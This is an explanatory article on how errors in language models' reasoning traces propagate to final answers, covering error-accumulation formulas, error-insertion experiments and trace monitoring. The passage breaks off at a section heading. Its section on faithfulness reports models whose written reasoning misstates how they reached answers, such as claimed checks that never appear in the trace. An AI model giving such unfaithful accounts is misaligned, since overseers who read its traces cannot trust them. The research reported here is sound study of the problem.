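# How errors in intermediate reasoning steps propagate to final LLM answers

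## Reasoning traces, steps and errors

A large language model is a neural network that predicts which words come next in a text. When a problem takes several steps to solve, current models usually write out their working, called the reasoning trace or, in many papers, the chain of thought, before answering. Traces for hard problems run to thousands of words and often contain mistakes. Sometimes later steps build on a mistake and lead to a wrong answer, which researchers call error propagation. Other mistakes don't affect the answer. Research on the subject tries to explain when mistakes propagate and to find the step responsible when an answer is wrong.

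### How a model writes a trace

The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network reads the whole text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end, and the process repeats with the longer text. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write this as a sequence of conditional draws. Each token of the trace comes from the model's distribution given the problem and all earlier trace tokens, and the answer comes from its distribution given the problem and the full trace.

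Once a model writes a wrong sum, the sum stays in the text as input to every later token, and the model can correct it only by writing more. Because the program samples each token, two runs from the same text can also reach different answers.

One run of a language model's network, called a forward pass, goes through a fixed number of layers. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass therefore struggles with any procedure whose length depends on the problem, such as a search that stops when it finds something. The model can get around this limit by writing down partial results for later passes to use. In an idealised analysis they cite, a transformer (the design behind most current language models) that may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n can simulate any Turing-machine computation of t(n) steps.

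The same arrangement also lets errors propagate. In later passes, the model processes a wrong partial result just as it would a right one, and nothing in the text marks it as wrong. But the original problem is still in the input, so the model has what it needs to redo the step.

### Reasoning models

At first, people had to prompt models to write reasoning traces. As Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts, researchers found in 2022 that models answered simple logic and mathematics problems better if the prompt included worked examples or just told them to "think step by step". Later models, called reasoning models, write traces without being asked. The research group Epoch AI dates the first reasoning models to September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1-mini and o1-preview. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning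 taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) details how researchers trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They sampled 16 outputs for each question and used a simple rule to give one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning between the right tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The algorithm then shifted the model towards outputs that earned more than their group's average. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Over the same training run, responses grew steadily longer as the model came to use hundreds to thousands of tokens to explore a problem. It also began to check its work and try alternatives, and at one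 point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply.

This kind of reward applies to the output as a whole. A trace that contains a wrong sum and recovers from it gets the same reward as one without errors, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to avoid wrong steps, only to recover from them. Such models therefore very likely write many wrong steps that don't affect the answer.

Traces have kept getting longer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 traces that a 14-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, generated for hard mathematics questions. They averaged 144 sentences, or 4,208 tokens. By early 2026, according to Bachmann and colleagues, reasoning models regularly needed 128,000 tokens for a difficult mathematics question.

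### Steps, prefixes and rollouts

Researchers studying a trace first divide it into *steps*, but their methods differ. Bogdan and colleagues treat each sentence as a step. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits some sentences in two, because a line like "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" states a result and then plans a check. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) divides traces at connectives such as "Therefore" and "However" and merges fragments shorter than 100 characters. These differences make it hard to compare counts of wrong steps across studies.

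The *prefix* at a given step is the problem plus the trace up to that step. If a researcher hands a prefix back to the model and lets it write on to an answer, the result is one *rollout*. Rollouts from the same prefix can end in different answers, so every prefix has a *continuation value*:

V(prefix) = the probability that a continuation sampled from this prefix ends in the correct answer.

Bachmann and colleagues use "potential" for the probability that a model reaches the correct answer from a given prefix of its reasoning. Researchers estimate it as the share of correct answers among many rollouts from that prefix. If 90 of 100 rollouts succeed from the prefix that ends just before a step, and 60 of 100 succeed from the prefix that includes it, the step lowered the model's chance of success by about 0.3, whether or not it looks correct to a reader.

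A *divergence* is a point where alternative continuations have markedly different chances of reaching the correct answer. One problem in *Thought Anchors* is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five digits at four bits each gives 20, and the trace initially works toward that answer. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. A continuation that checks the leading digit is far more likely to reach 19 than one that relies on the multiplication alone.

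A *bottleneck* is a step or state on which much of the later reasoning depends, so an error there affects many paths to the answer. Steps that combine several lines of reasoning are likely candidates. Banfi and colleagues found that overloaded steps of this kind were associated with incorrect traces.

### One wrong sum, four endings

Take a small problem. A library buys 27 books on Monday and 38 on Tuesday, then lends out 19 of Tuesday's books. How many of the new books are still on the shelf? The total is 65, and taking away 19 leaves 46. Now suppose that the trace opens with "27 + 38 = 55", a forgotten carry. It could go on in any of these ways:

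| Ending | Text after "27 + 38 = 55" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error propagation | "55 − 19 = 36." | 36 (wrong) |
| Self-correction | "Wait, 7 + 8 is 15, so the total is 65. 65 − 19 = 46." | 46 |
| Silent bypass | "65 − 19 = 46." | 46 |
| Abandoned branch | "Alternatively, start with Tuesday: 38 − 19 = 19, and 27 + 19 = 46." | 46 |

The first three names come from Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Jia and Mu take a correct trace, alter one step, cut everything after it and make the model continue. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar test that inserts an error such as 3 + 4 = 6.

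In a silent bypass, the trace gives a wrong result, but the next line uses the correct one without comment. Here, the trace gives the sum of 27 and 38 as 55, and the next line uses 65. Both numbers are still in the input, so a model that can add them within a forward pass doesn't need the written total. Jia and Mu explain most bypasses on grade-school arithmetic this way.

On an abandoned branch, by contrast, the wrong total is never corrected, and the steps that lead to 46 don't use it. Long traces try many approaches, so a reader has to distinguish false claims from changes of plan. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, illustrate the distinction with an example from physics. Dropping an approach after applying conservation of energy correctly is not an error, but applying the law incorrectly is, even if the trace then drops the approach and the answer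 doesn't depend on it.

How often each ending occurs varies a great deal with the model and the difficulty of the task.

### Four things that can be wrong with a step

"Error" is an imprecise term. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found that the field's terminology is poorly standardised and separated several criteria that papers tend to conflate. Tracing errors requires distinguishing four properties.

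A step may be *false*, like "27 + 38 = 55".

A step may *not follow* from its premises, which is different from being false. "55 − 19 = 36, so 36 books remain" follows from the line before it, but its conclusion is false. Conversely, a step can be true but unsupported. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. The problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of values for n = 2, found that it failed, and correctly concluded that no n from 2 upwards works. It credited a "careful examination of the constraints" that does not appear in the trace.

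A step is *unused* if, as far as the text shows, no later step leading to the answer relies on it. Unused steps can be true or false. Lee and colleagues report that most erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces are unused.

Finally, a step is *harmful* if it lowers the continuation value. False steps often do, but a true step that follows from the earlier ones can too, if it starts the model on an approach that is unlikely to succeed. Bachmann and colleagues use the term "tangents" for approaches that look good at first but end in a dead end or a wrong answer. A false step can also be harmless, as in the last three rows of the table.

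A reader who marks the trace line by line and a researcher who measures continuation values may locate the error at different steps, and both may be right because they are answering different questions.

### What the final answer hides

Most benchmarks score only the final answer. In the library problem, a grader who sees "36" knows that something failed, but not where. The total may have been 55, or it may have been 65 and the subtraction off by ten. A grader who sees "46" cannot tell a clean trace from any of the three in which the first line is wrong. Nwadike and colleagues make much the same objection, that answer accuracy gives little help in diagnosing the process behind an individual solution.

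Yeadon and colleagues measured how often checking only the final answer misses a reasoning error. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems, and write the working in numbered steps. Physicists then looked for the first false step in 174 of the 237 solutions. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (which had also written a third of the solutions), did the same for all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had the right answer and no reasoning error, and 83 had a wrong answer. The other 24 had the right answer but contained a reasoning error, so checking only the answer would pass them.

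Most of those 24 errors did little harm. Eight were on an exploratory branch or the model corrected them, seven concerned side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect what the question asked for. In the remaining two, the argument for the answer failed and the answer was correct by chance. In one, part of the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is fitted to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency falls because of the added mass. In the other, the model had to count how many values in a spectrum are below 14. It wrongly treated two of them, about 11.79 and 11.85, as identical, but the count was still correct because both are below 14.

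Two cases in 237 are too few to estimate a rate, and the lead author had to adjudicate the label for 16 of the 24. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a much higher figure for flawed working in general, from the 2024 benchmark ProcessBench, where invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. That figure comes from older models and counts any invalid step, not just those that the answer depends on.

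The answer key can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective. Checking against such an answer can reject a sound trace or accept an unsound one.

### The trace and the computation behind it

A written trace does not necessarily describe the computation that produced the answer. In a silent bypass, for example, the text gives 55 but the next line uses 65, and the trace does not show what produced the 65. Jia and Mu distinguish whether the text constrains the answer from whether it describes what the network did internally. Researchers can test the first by editing the text and checking whether the answer changes, but such edits cannot settle the second.

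Arcuschin and colleagues looked for mismatches without editing anything. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked the reverse, it mostly answered no again, but argued that "south of" means little between continents. Each argument is plausible alone, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards "no" before it produced either one. By a strict criterion, GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern on about 13% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%. Some of these cases may occur because rewording a question can lead a model to retrieve different facts. That does not explain the pairs in which the model cited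 the same facts both times and changed only the argument.

William Merrill, who co-wrote a 2024 paper in which strings of dots could work in place of a readable trace, told Quanta Magazine that "there's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense." Traces can still be used to study errors, because if changing a step changes the answer, the step had an effect, whether or not it describes the network's inner workings. But readers can conclude less from a trace that looks clean, so Arcuschin and colleagues think traces are better suited to discounting bad answers than to certifying good ones.

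OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models. Researchers who want to edit a trace, resample from the middle of it or examine the network's internals while it runs have to use a model with public weights, as most experiments on error propagation do.

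## How errors accumulate over many steps

If every step carries some risk of error, longer reasoning traces should fail more often. How much more often depends on whether the LLM corrects its errors and how many of the steps the answer needs. Three simple models of error accumulation make different assumptions about these two factors, and for similar error rates their predictions range from near-certain failure to success most of the time.

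### Independent errors

Suppose that a solution needs n steps, that each step fails with probability e whatever happened before, and that the model never repairs a failure. Then

P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, success is about 37% at 100 steps and under 1% at 500. It halves roughly every 69 steps.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this argument famous in 2023 with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token at a time. In his slides for the lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun defines e as the chance that a token takes the output outside the set of correct answers, and calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls Auto-Regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

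*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. Accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as the problems grew, and GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. When the models wrote out their working, the researchers compared every intermediate value with the correct one. Some wrong values came from a faulty operation on correct inputs, but usually more came from error propagation, meaning a correct operation on inputs that were already wrong.

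The same formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps a model can take before its success rate drops to s:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, while one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance on a 693-step task. This gain of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Exponential decay alone therefore doesn't rule out long tasks, because their feasible length depends on how small the per-step error rate can get.

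### Errors with repair

Now let the model repair an error with probability r at each step. A run that is on track stays there with probability 1 − e, and a run that is off track returns with probability r. The chance s(n) of being on track after n steps is therefore

s(n) = (1 − e) · s(n−1) + r · (1 − s(n−1))

and for a run that starts on track this works out as

s(n) = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] · (1 − e − r)ⁿ

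The last term shrinks towards zero as the trace gets longer, so success levels off at r/(e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.05, that is about 83%.

Dziri and colleagues derived the same limit but were pessimistic because they expected r to be far smaller than e. In their proof, a run recovers only by luck, when a wrong input happens to produce the right output. If r is a hundredth of e, success levels off at about 1%. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) takes the proof to imply that propagation should overwhelm recovery in long chains. That is reasonable for a system that can only apply the next operation to the last result, but a reasoning model can reread the problem and its earlier steps, so its recovery need not depend on luck.

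The disagreement is then about the size of r relative to e, which can be measured. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) proposes fitting both curves to the success rates, at different lengths, of models whose output is verified by a strict checker, but gives no results.

The repair model assumes that a run can recover from any error at any later time, which is too optimistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a version in which an error first contaminates a run, and the contaminated run then either recovers or fails for good. Suppose that in the example above an off-track run also has a 1% chance per step of failing for good. The chance of success then keeps falling instead of levelling off, but in the long run it halves only about every 475 steps, compared with every 69 without repair.

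### A few pivotal steps

Both models so far treat all steps alike. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, instead divide the n tokens of an output into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and a remainder that grammar and the preceding text largely determine:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

If e_non is close to zero, success depends on k and very little on length. The table compares the three models. The last column is for five pivotal steps that each fail 5% of the time.

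| Steps | Independent errors (e = 0.01) | With repair (r = 0.05) | Five pivotal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 92% | 77% |
| 100 | 37% | 83% | 77% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 83% | 77% |

The last column stays flat only if k stops growing as the output gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that it does, or at least that it grows more slowly than n, but their main evidence, a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, doesn't establish this. If that share stays at 9% in longer texts, k grows in proportion to n and success still decays exponentially, though more slowly. They describe the model as a synthesis, and nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

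They also argue that independent errors can't explain why majority voting works. In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. This raised accuracy on the grade-school math benchmark GSM8K by 17.9 points in one experiment. But majority voting can work even when errors are independent, because wrong runs can scatter over many different answers while the correct runs all agree.

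*Faith and Fate* itself contains better evidence that steps differ in importance. On four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size absent from the training examples, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many products. Whatever the cause, a correct answer did not require every written step to be right, although (1 − e)ⁿ assumes that it does.

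### What dependence does to the formula

Real errors are not independent, but it is easy to get the direction of the effect wrong. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the formula with a 5% error rate and treats the result as an upper bound on success, on the grounds that an error that makes the next step harder can only reduce success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* makes the opposite claim, that dependence can raise the chance of an error-free run well above the formula's result.

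At the same average error rate, more runs finish without an error when errors cluster in the same runs than when they are independent. If two steps each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both steps succeed in 81% of runs. If the two steps always fail together, both succeed in 90%. When errors are never repaired, a failure that makes the next step harder doesn't lower the success rate, because that run has already failed.

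When a model can repair its errors, making further errors does harm, because the model then has more to fix. It therefore matters whether one error makes others more likely.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues built a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each five-letter word in a set a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told the models to give the total without any reasoning.

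All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns was therefore falling. Wrong totals carried over from earlier turns don't fully explain the fall, since Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

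Accuracy could fall over a long conversation because of the conversation's length or because of the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still somewhat below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many mistakes another mistake is a likely continuation.

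Larger models were better at handling long histories but not at handling errors in them. Three models of more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy still fell as the researchers added errors to that history. Removing older turns from the input improved Gemma3-12B's performance, which is consistent with old mistakes causing the decline.

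Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, however, were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Ordinary models prompted to reason step by step still conditioned on their errors. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the thinking models did not. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task rather than a likely continuation, and these models start each turn without their earlier reasoning in the input. Their traces also did not refer back to the earlier answers. The result is therefore limited evidence about a single long trace, where earlier errors remain in the input and later steps refer to them.

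Reasoning also let models complete far more additions in one turn. Given many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add even four numbers without reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, could add over 100. At a required accuracy of 80%, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5's figure corresponds to about one unrepaired error in 10,000 additions. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing the models with each other.

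### Losing track of a changing state

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied tasks in which a model must keep track of more information than a running total. In their main test, PermutationProbe, the model must rearrange a list of 8, 12 or 16 elements into a target order by swapping neighbours. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and ranges from 1 to 60. A program applies the model's swaps and accepts only an exact match with the target order. Twelve models, released in 2024 and 2025, each attempted 5,000 puzzles.

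GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and under 10% beyond depth 50. Accuracy fell below 50% at depths ranging from 19 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for the reasoning model o3-mini.

The decline is steeper than a constant error rate would produce. A constant rate of 2.5% per step gives the observed 78% at depth 10 but predicts 47% at depth 30. Guo and colleagues instead let the error rate rise with depth d:

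e(d) = e₀ + g·d

If the error rate starts at e₀ = 0.02 and rises by g = 0.001 per step, it reaches 3% at step 10 and 5% at step 30, and the chance of completing n steps without an error is at most about exp(−0.02n − 0.0005n²). A statistical test on GPT-4o's results favoured the rising rate over a constant one. A step was also more likely to be wrong when the previous step was wrong.

Deeper puzzles are also harder to plan, so the fall in accuracy could come from choosing bad swaps rather than from losing track of the list. Guo and colleagues measured the second problem separately by comparing the arrangements written in the trace with those that the model's own swaps would have produced. The overlap (shared arrangements as a fraction of all arrangements in either set) fell from 0.83 at depth 5 to 0.45 at depth 20 and 0.04 at depth 50. By then the model was planning from a list that no longer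 matched the real one, so it would have gone wrong even with a sensible plan.

It is less clear why the error rate rises. The paper attributes the rise to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, spreading more thinly as the trace grows. In five open-weight models, more diffuse attention was associated with lower accuracy (correlations of −0.68 to −0.74), but both change with depth, so they would correlate to some extent even if neither affected the other. The paper estimates that the measured spreading accounts for only about 11% of the rise in the error rate. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 optimal solutions added just 0.9 points. The paper interprets this small gain as a sign of an architectural limit, but one small model and one dataset are weak evidence for that.

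### Snowballing and the size of an error

In *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, Gan, Liao and Liu (2025) suppose that each written step r imperfectly expresses an implicit thought t. The information lost at a step is H(t|r), the uncertainty about the thought that remains after reading the text. The "snowball error" is the sum of these losses over all earlier steps. From this they derive a minimum probability of error at each step, which depends on the average loss so far.

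The minimum therefore rises only if the losses get bigger from step to step. If every step loses the same amount, the total grows but the average stays the same. The proof assumes that later steps convey less about the thoughts behind them, so the only support for snowballing comes from the experiment. Gan and colleagues ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and estimated how much information each response shared with the reference answer. The shared information per token fell almost exponentially as responses got longer. But the experiment compares long responses with short ones, not late steps with early ones in the same response, so it can't show that a trace deteriorates as it goes on.

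For convenience, they then assume that the chance of a correct step falls exponentially with its position. Once that chance drops below 100%, each step would be only 37% as likely to be correct as the one before. GPT-4o's results on PermutationProbe show no drop that steep.

All of these models count steps as right or wrong. For a numerical quantity, the size of the error matters too. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) distinguishes three regimes in a simplified transformer, according to what each step does to the error it inherits. Suppose that every step adds a new error of size 1 and multiplies the existing error by a:

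- If a = 0.9, the total levels off at 10.
- If a = 1, it reaches 100 after 100 steps.
- If a = 1.1, it reaches about 138,000 after 100 steps.

The running total in the dictionary task has a = 1, because an error of ten is still an error of ten after later steps. The error grows in a calculation that repeatedly multiplies its last result by a number above one, and shrinks in one that converges on a solution from any starting point.

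### Wrong steps in worked examples

*A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2024) shows how access to the original problem can reduce error propagation. It analyses a one-layer transformer that receives worked examples, each with an input x, an intermediate value z and an answer y. For a new x, the model first predicts z, then y. If it predicts y from z alone, any error in z carries over to y. If it can also use x, the best setting puts less weight on z, so an error in z affects y less. This resembles the silent bypass in the library problem.

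Random noise added to the final answers in the worked examples made almost no difference once there were many examples, but noise added to the inputs or intermediate values clearly increased the model's error. This experiment tested errors in the examples rather than in the model's own trace, and the proof covers only a two-step linear problem.

In a follow-up test on real models, Cui and colleagues put deliberately wrong solutions into the prompt, labelled them as wrong and explained the mistakes. This usually improved accuracy, with Gemini Pro rising from 58.2% to 64.8% at tracking shuffled objects. Without the explanations, GPT-3.5-Turbo lost most of the benefit, and its accuracy on date problems fell slightly below the baseline. In the dictionary task, earlier errors were not marked as wrong, and they made further errors more likely. The harm an error in the input does may therefore depend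 partly on whether the text identifies it as an error.

### Which model fits which task

The independent-error formula fits best for long, exact procedures in which every step matters and nothing prompts the model to check its work, such as the dictionary task without reasoning or a long series of swaps. Even then, it needs an error rate that rises as the task goes on, because with a constant rate estimated from short tasks, it overestimates accuracy on long ones.

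An error model without repair fits badly for the long traces that reasoning models write on mathematics problems. For at least half of all 128,000-token traces to contain no unrepaired error, such errors could occur at most about once per 185,000 tokens. Reasoning models make mistakes far more often than that, and Lee and colleagues found that most of the erroneous steps play no part in the answer. A model with repair suits these traces better, provided that it allows for some permanent errors.

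The pivotal-step model suits problems that depend on one or two decisions, like the base-16 problem, where the answer depends on noticing that the leading digit needs only three bits. A trace can contain thousands of tokens of routine arithmetic around such a decision without much added risk. Many real problems probably involve both slips that the model can easily repair and a few wrong decisions that it can't, because nothing later in the trace contradicts them.

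## What models do after a wrong step

Whether long traces usually succeed depends on how often models recover from their errors. Researchers measure this by inserting an error into a trace and letting the model continue. Recovery rates vary with the difficulty of the task, the size of the model and whether its training included long reasoning. The measured rates are probably too high, because models seem to recover from inserted errors more easily than from their own.

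### How to insert an error

The usual method, which Jia and Mu used, is to alter one step of a correct trace, delete the steps after it, and have the model continue. Deleting these steps matters because they often repeat the correct value, which the model could copy.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on how a model responds to a wrong step, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tests. A second model rewrote one sentence of each reasoning trace to include a mistake. In one question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. When the rewritten sentence said 20% instead of 24%, the first model calculated 6% rather than 7.2%, found that 6% was not an option and picked a different wrong answer.

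The score for each test is roughly the share of answers that changed. It was 0.52 for algebra word problems but only 0.07 for easy school science, where the model got 96% right with or without a trace. A model that doesn't need its trace is less likely to follow an error in it. But a model can also follow a trace that adds little accuracy. On a test of logical reasoning, writing a trace raised accuracy by only one point, yet the score was 0.31, the second highest of the eight tests.

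When an error doesn't change a model's final answer, the answer alone doesn't show how the model recovered. Evelyn Yee and colleagues studied this in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* by changing numbers in correct solutions to school word problems and reading the models' continuations by hand. When they raised one number by 1 in a GSM8K solution, GPT-4 still reached the correct answer 79% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 68% and Llama 3 70B 32%. About two thirds of GPT-4's recoveries were visible in the text, as a comment on the error, a repeated calculation or a restatement of the correct value, but almost none of Claude's were.

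### Propagation on easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu used the method to study when a model follows a wrong step. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. They tested it on GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). They kept 7,691 questions that Gemma had answered correctly in at least three steps, and altered one step about 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the trace. This gave 21,238 continuations that they could classify.

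They applied the first two kinds of alteration in the table to GSM8K and the other five to MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, so the two groups' rates are not directly comparable.

| Alteration | What it does | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic change | Replaces a number | 8.6% |
| Operation swap | Replaces an operator, such as plus with minus | 2.6% |
| Confidence injection | Asserts a wrong answer with certainty | 36.8% |
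| Wrong elimination | Rules out the correct answer | 34.0% |
| Reversed logic | Flips a conclusion | 32.8% |
| False analogy | Adds a misleading comparison | 29.6% |
| Premise contradiction | Negates a factual claim | 19.3% |

Jia and Mu then repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The next table gives each model's rate of error propagation, with its ordinary accuracy on the benchmark in brackets.

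| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors propagated more often on benchmarks where the model was less accurate. The type of alteration could have caused this, since only GSM8K had numerical alterations, so Jia and Mu tested the missing combinations of benchmark and alteration type on Gemma. Wrong numbers asserted in words on GSM8K propagated in 6.5% of cases, close to the 3.9% for numerical alterations. Numerical alterations on BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems propagated in 64.5% of cases.

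The best evidence that difficulty affects error propagation comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where every question has four options and every subject had the same five alterations. Errors propagated in 7.5% of continuations on high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, and in 52.2% on college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%.

Jia and Mu also fitted a statistical model that attributes 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of alteration, which understates the importance of type. On multistep arithmetic, numerical alterations propagated in 64.5% of cases but verbal ones in only 18.6%, probably because a wrong number spoils the calculation directly, while a false claim about the answer leaves it intact. On two other computational tasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions and counting objects, numerical alterations did slightly less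 harm than verbal ones.

Errors also propagated more often when they came early. Those a quarter of the way through the reasoning propagated 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for those three quarters of the way through. This is partly because more later steps can build on an early error.

The propagation rate for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two annotators checked 500 of the continuations, including 35 from BIG-Bench Hard that the scoring program had counted as propagation. In 14 of those 35, the final answer was correct, and the program had usually misread a stray letter "A" as the answer. In a small random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, the annotators found propagation in 6 of 25 continuations, while the program had found it in 11. That is still a higher rate than the annotators found on MMLU (4 of 27) or GSM8K (0 of 8).

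It is also unclear whether the error itself changed the answer. When a problem is near the limit of a model's ability, a harmless rewording might also cause a wrong answer, and Jia and Mu report no test of this. They do show that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the altered step's distinctive words than silent bypasses did, which suggests that at least some of those continuations built on the error.

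### Telling bypass from self-correction

Jia and Mu tried to separate silent bypass from self-correction among the continuations that still reached the correct answer. They first searched for words like "wait" and "actually", then had another language model, Claude Haiku, classify the unclear cases using written instructions. By this method, bypass made up 94.5% of all continuations on GSM8K, 41.5% on MMLU and 37.4% on BIG-Bench Hard.

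These shares depend heavily on the instructions given to the judge. When Jia and Mu had it classify the 15,336 non-propagating continuations under four different sets of instructions, the proportion labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. In one trace, the altered step stated that "not(True)" is True, and the model went on to evaluate the expression with the correct value, False, without comment. Under the original instructions, this counts as self-correction because the model used the correct value, but under stricter ones it counts as bypass because nothing in the text shows that the model noticed the error.

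The propagation rate was the same under all four only because it did not depend on the judge. Any continuation with a wrong final answer counted as propagation, and the judge saw only the rest. The human annotators agreed with the stricter reading. Of 119 continuations that the original method had labelled as self-correction, they classed 86 as bypass.

Yee and colleagues defined visible recovery differently, counting any case where the model wrote the correct value straight after the wrong one, even without remarking on the error. Reported rates of self-correction are therefore comparable only between studies that define it the same way.

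### What this means for monitoring

Jia and Mu argue that monitoring traces for mistakes, whether by a person or a second model, is least informative on easy tasks and hardest to act on for difficult ones. On easy tasks the answer often doesn't depend on the written steps, so an error in the trace can be a false alarm and a clean trace is weak evidence that the answer is right. On hard tasks an error in the trace is a real warning, but the model may already have used it in later steps by the time a monitor reacts.

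The second half of the argument applies only to monitors that try to correct an answer while the model is still writing. A monitor that reads the finished trace can still reject the answer before anyone uses it. Rejecting an answer because of a wrong step is more justified on hard tasks, where the error is more likely to affect the answer, so this kind of monitoring is more useful where answers are least reliable.

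### Larger models and more obvious errors

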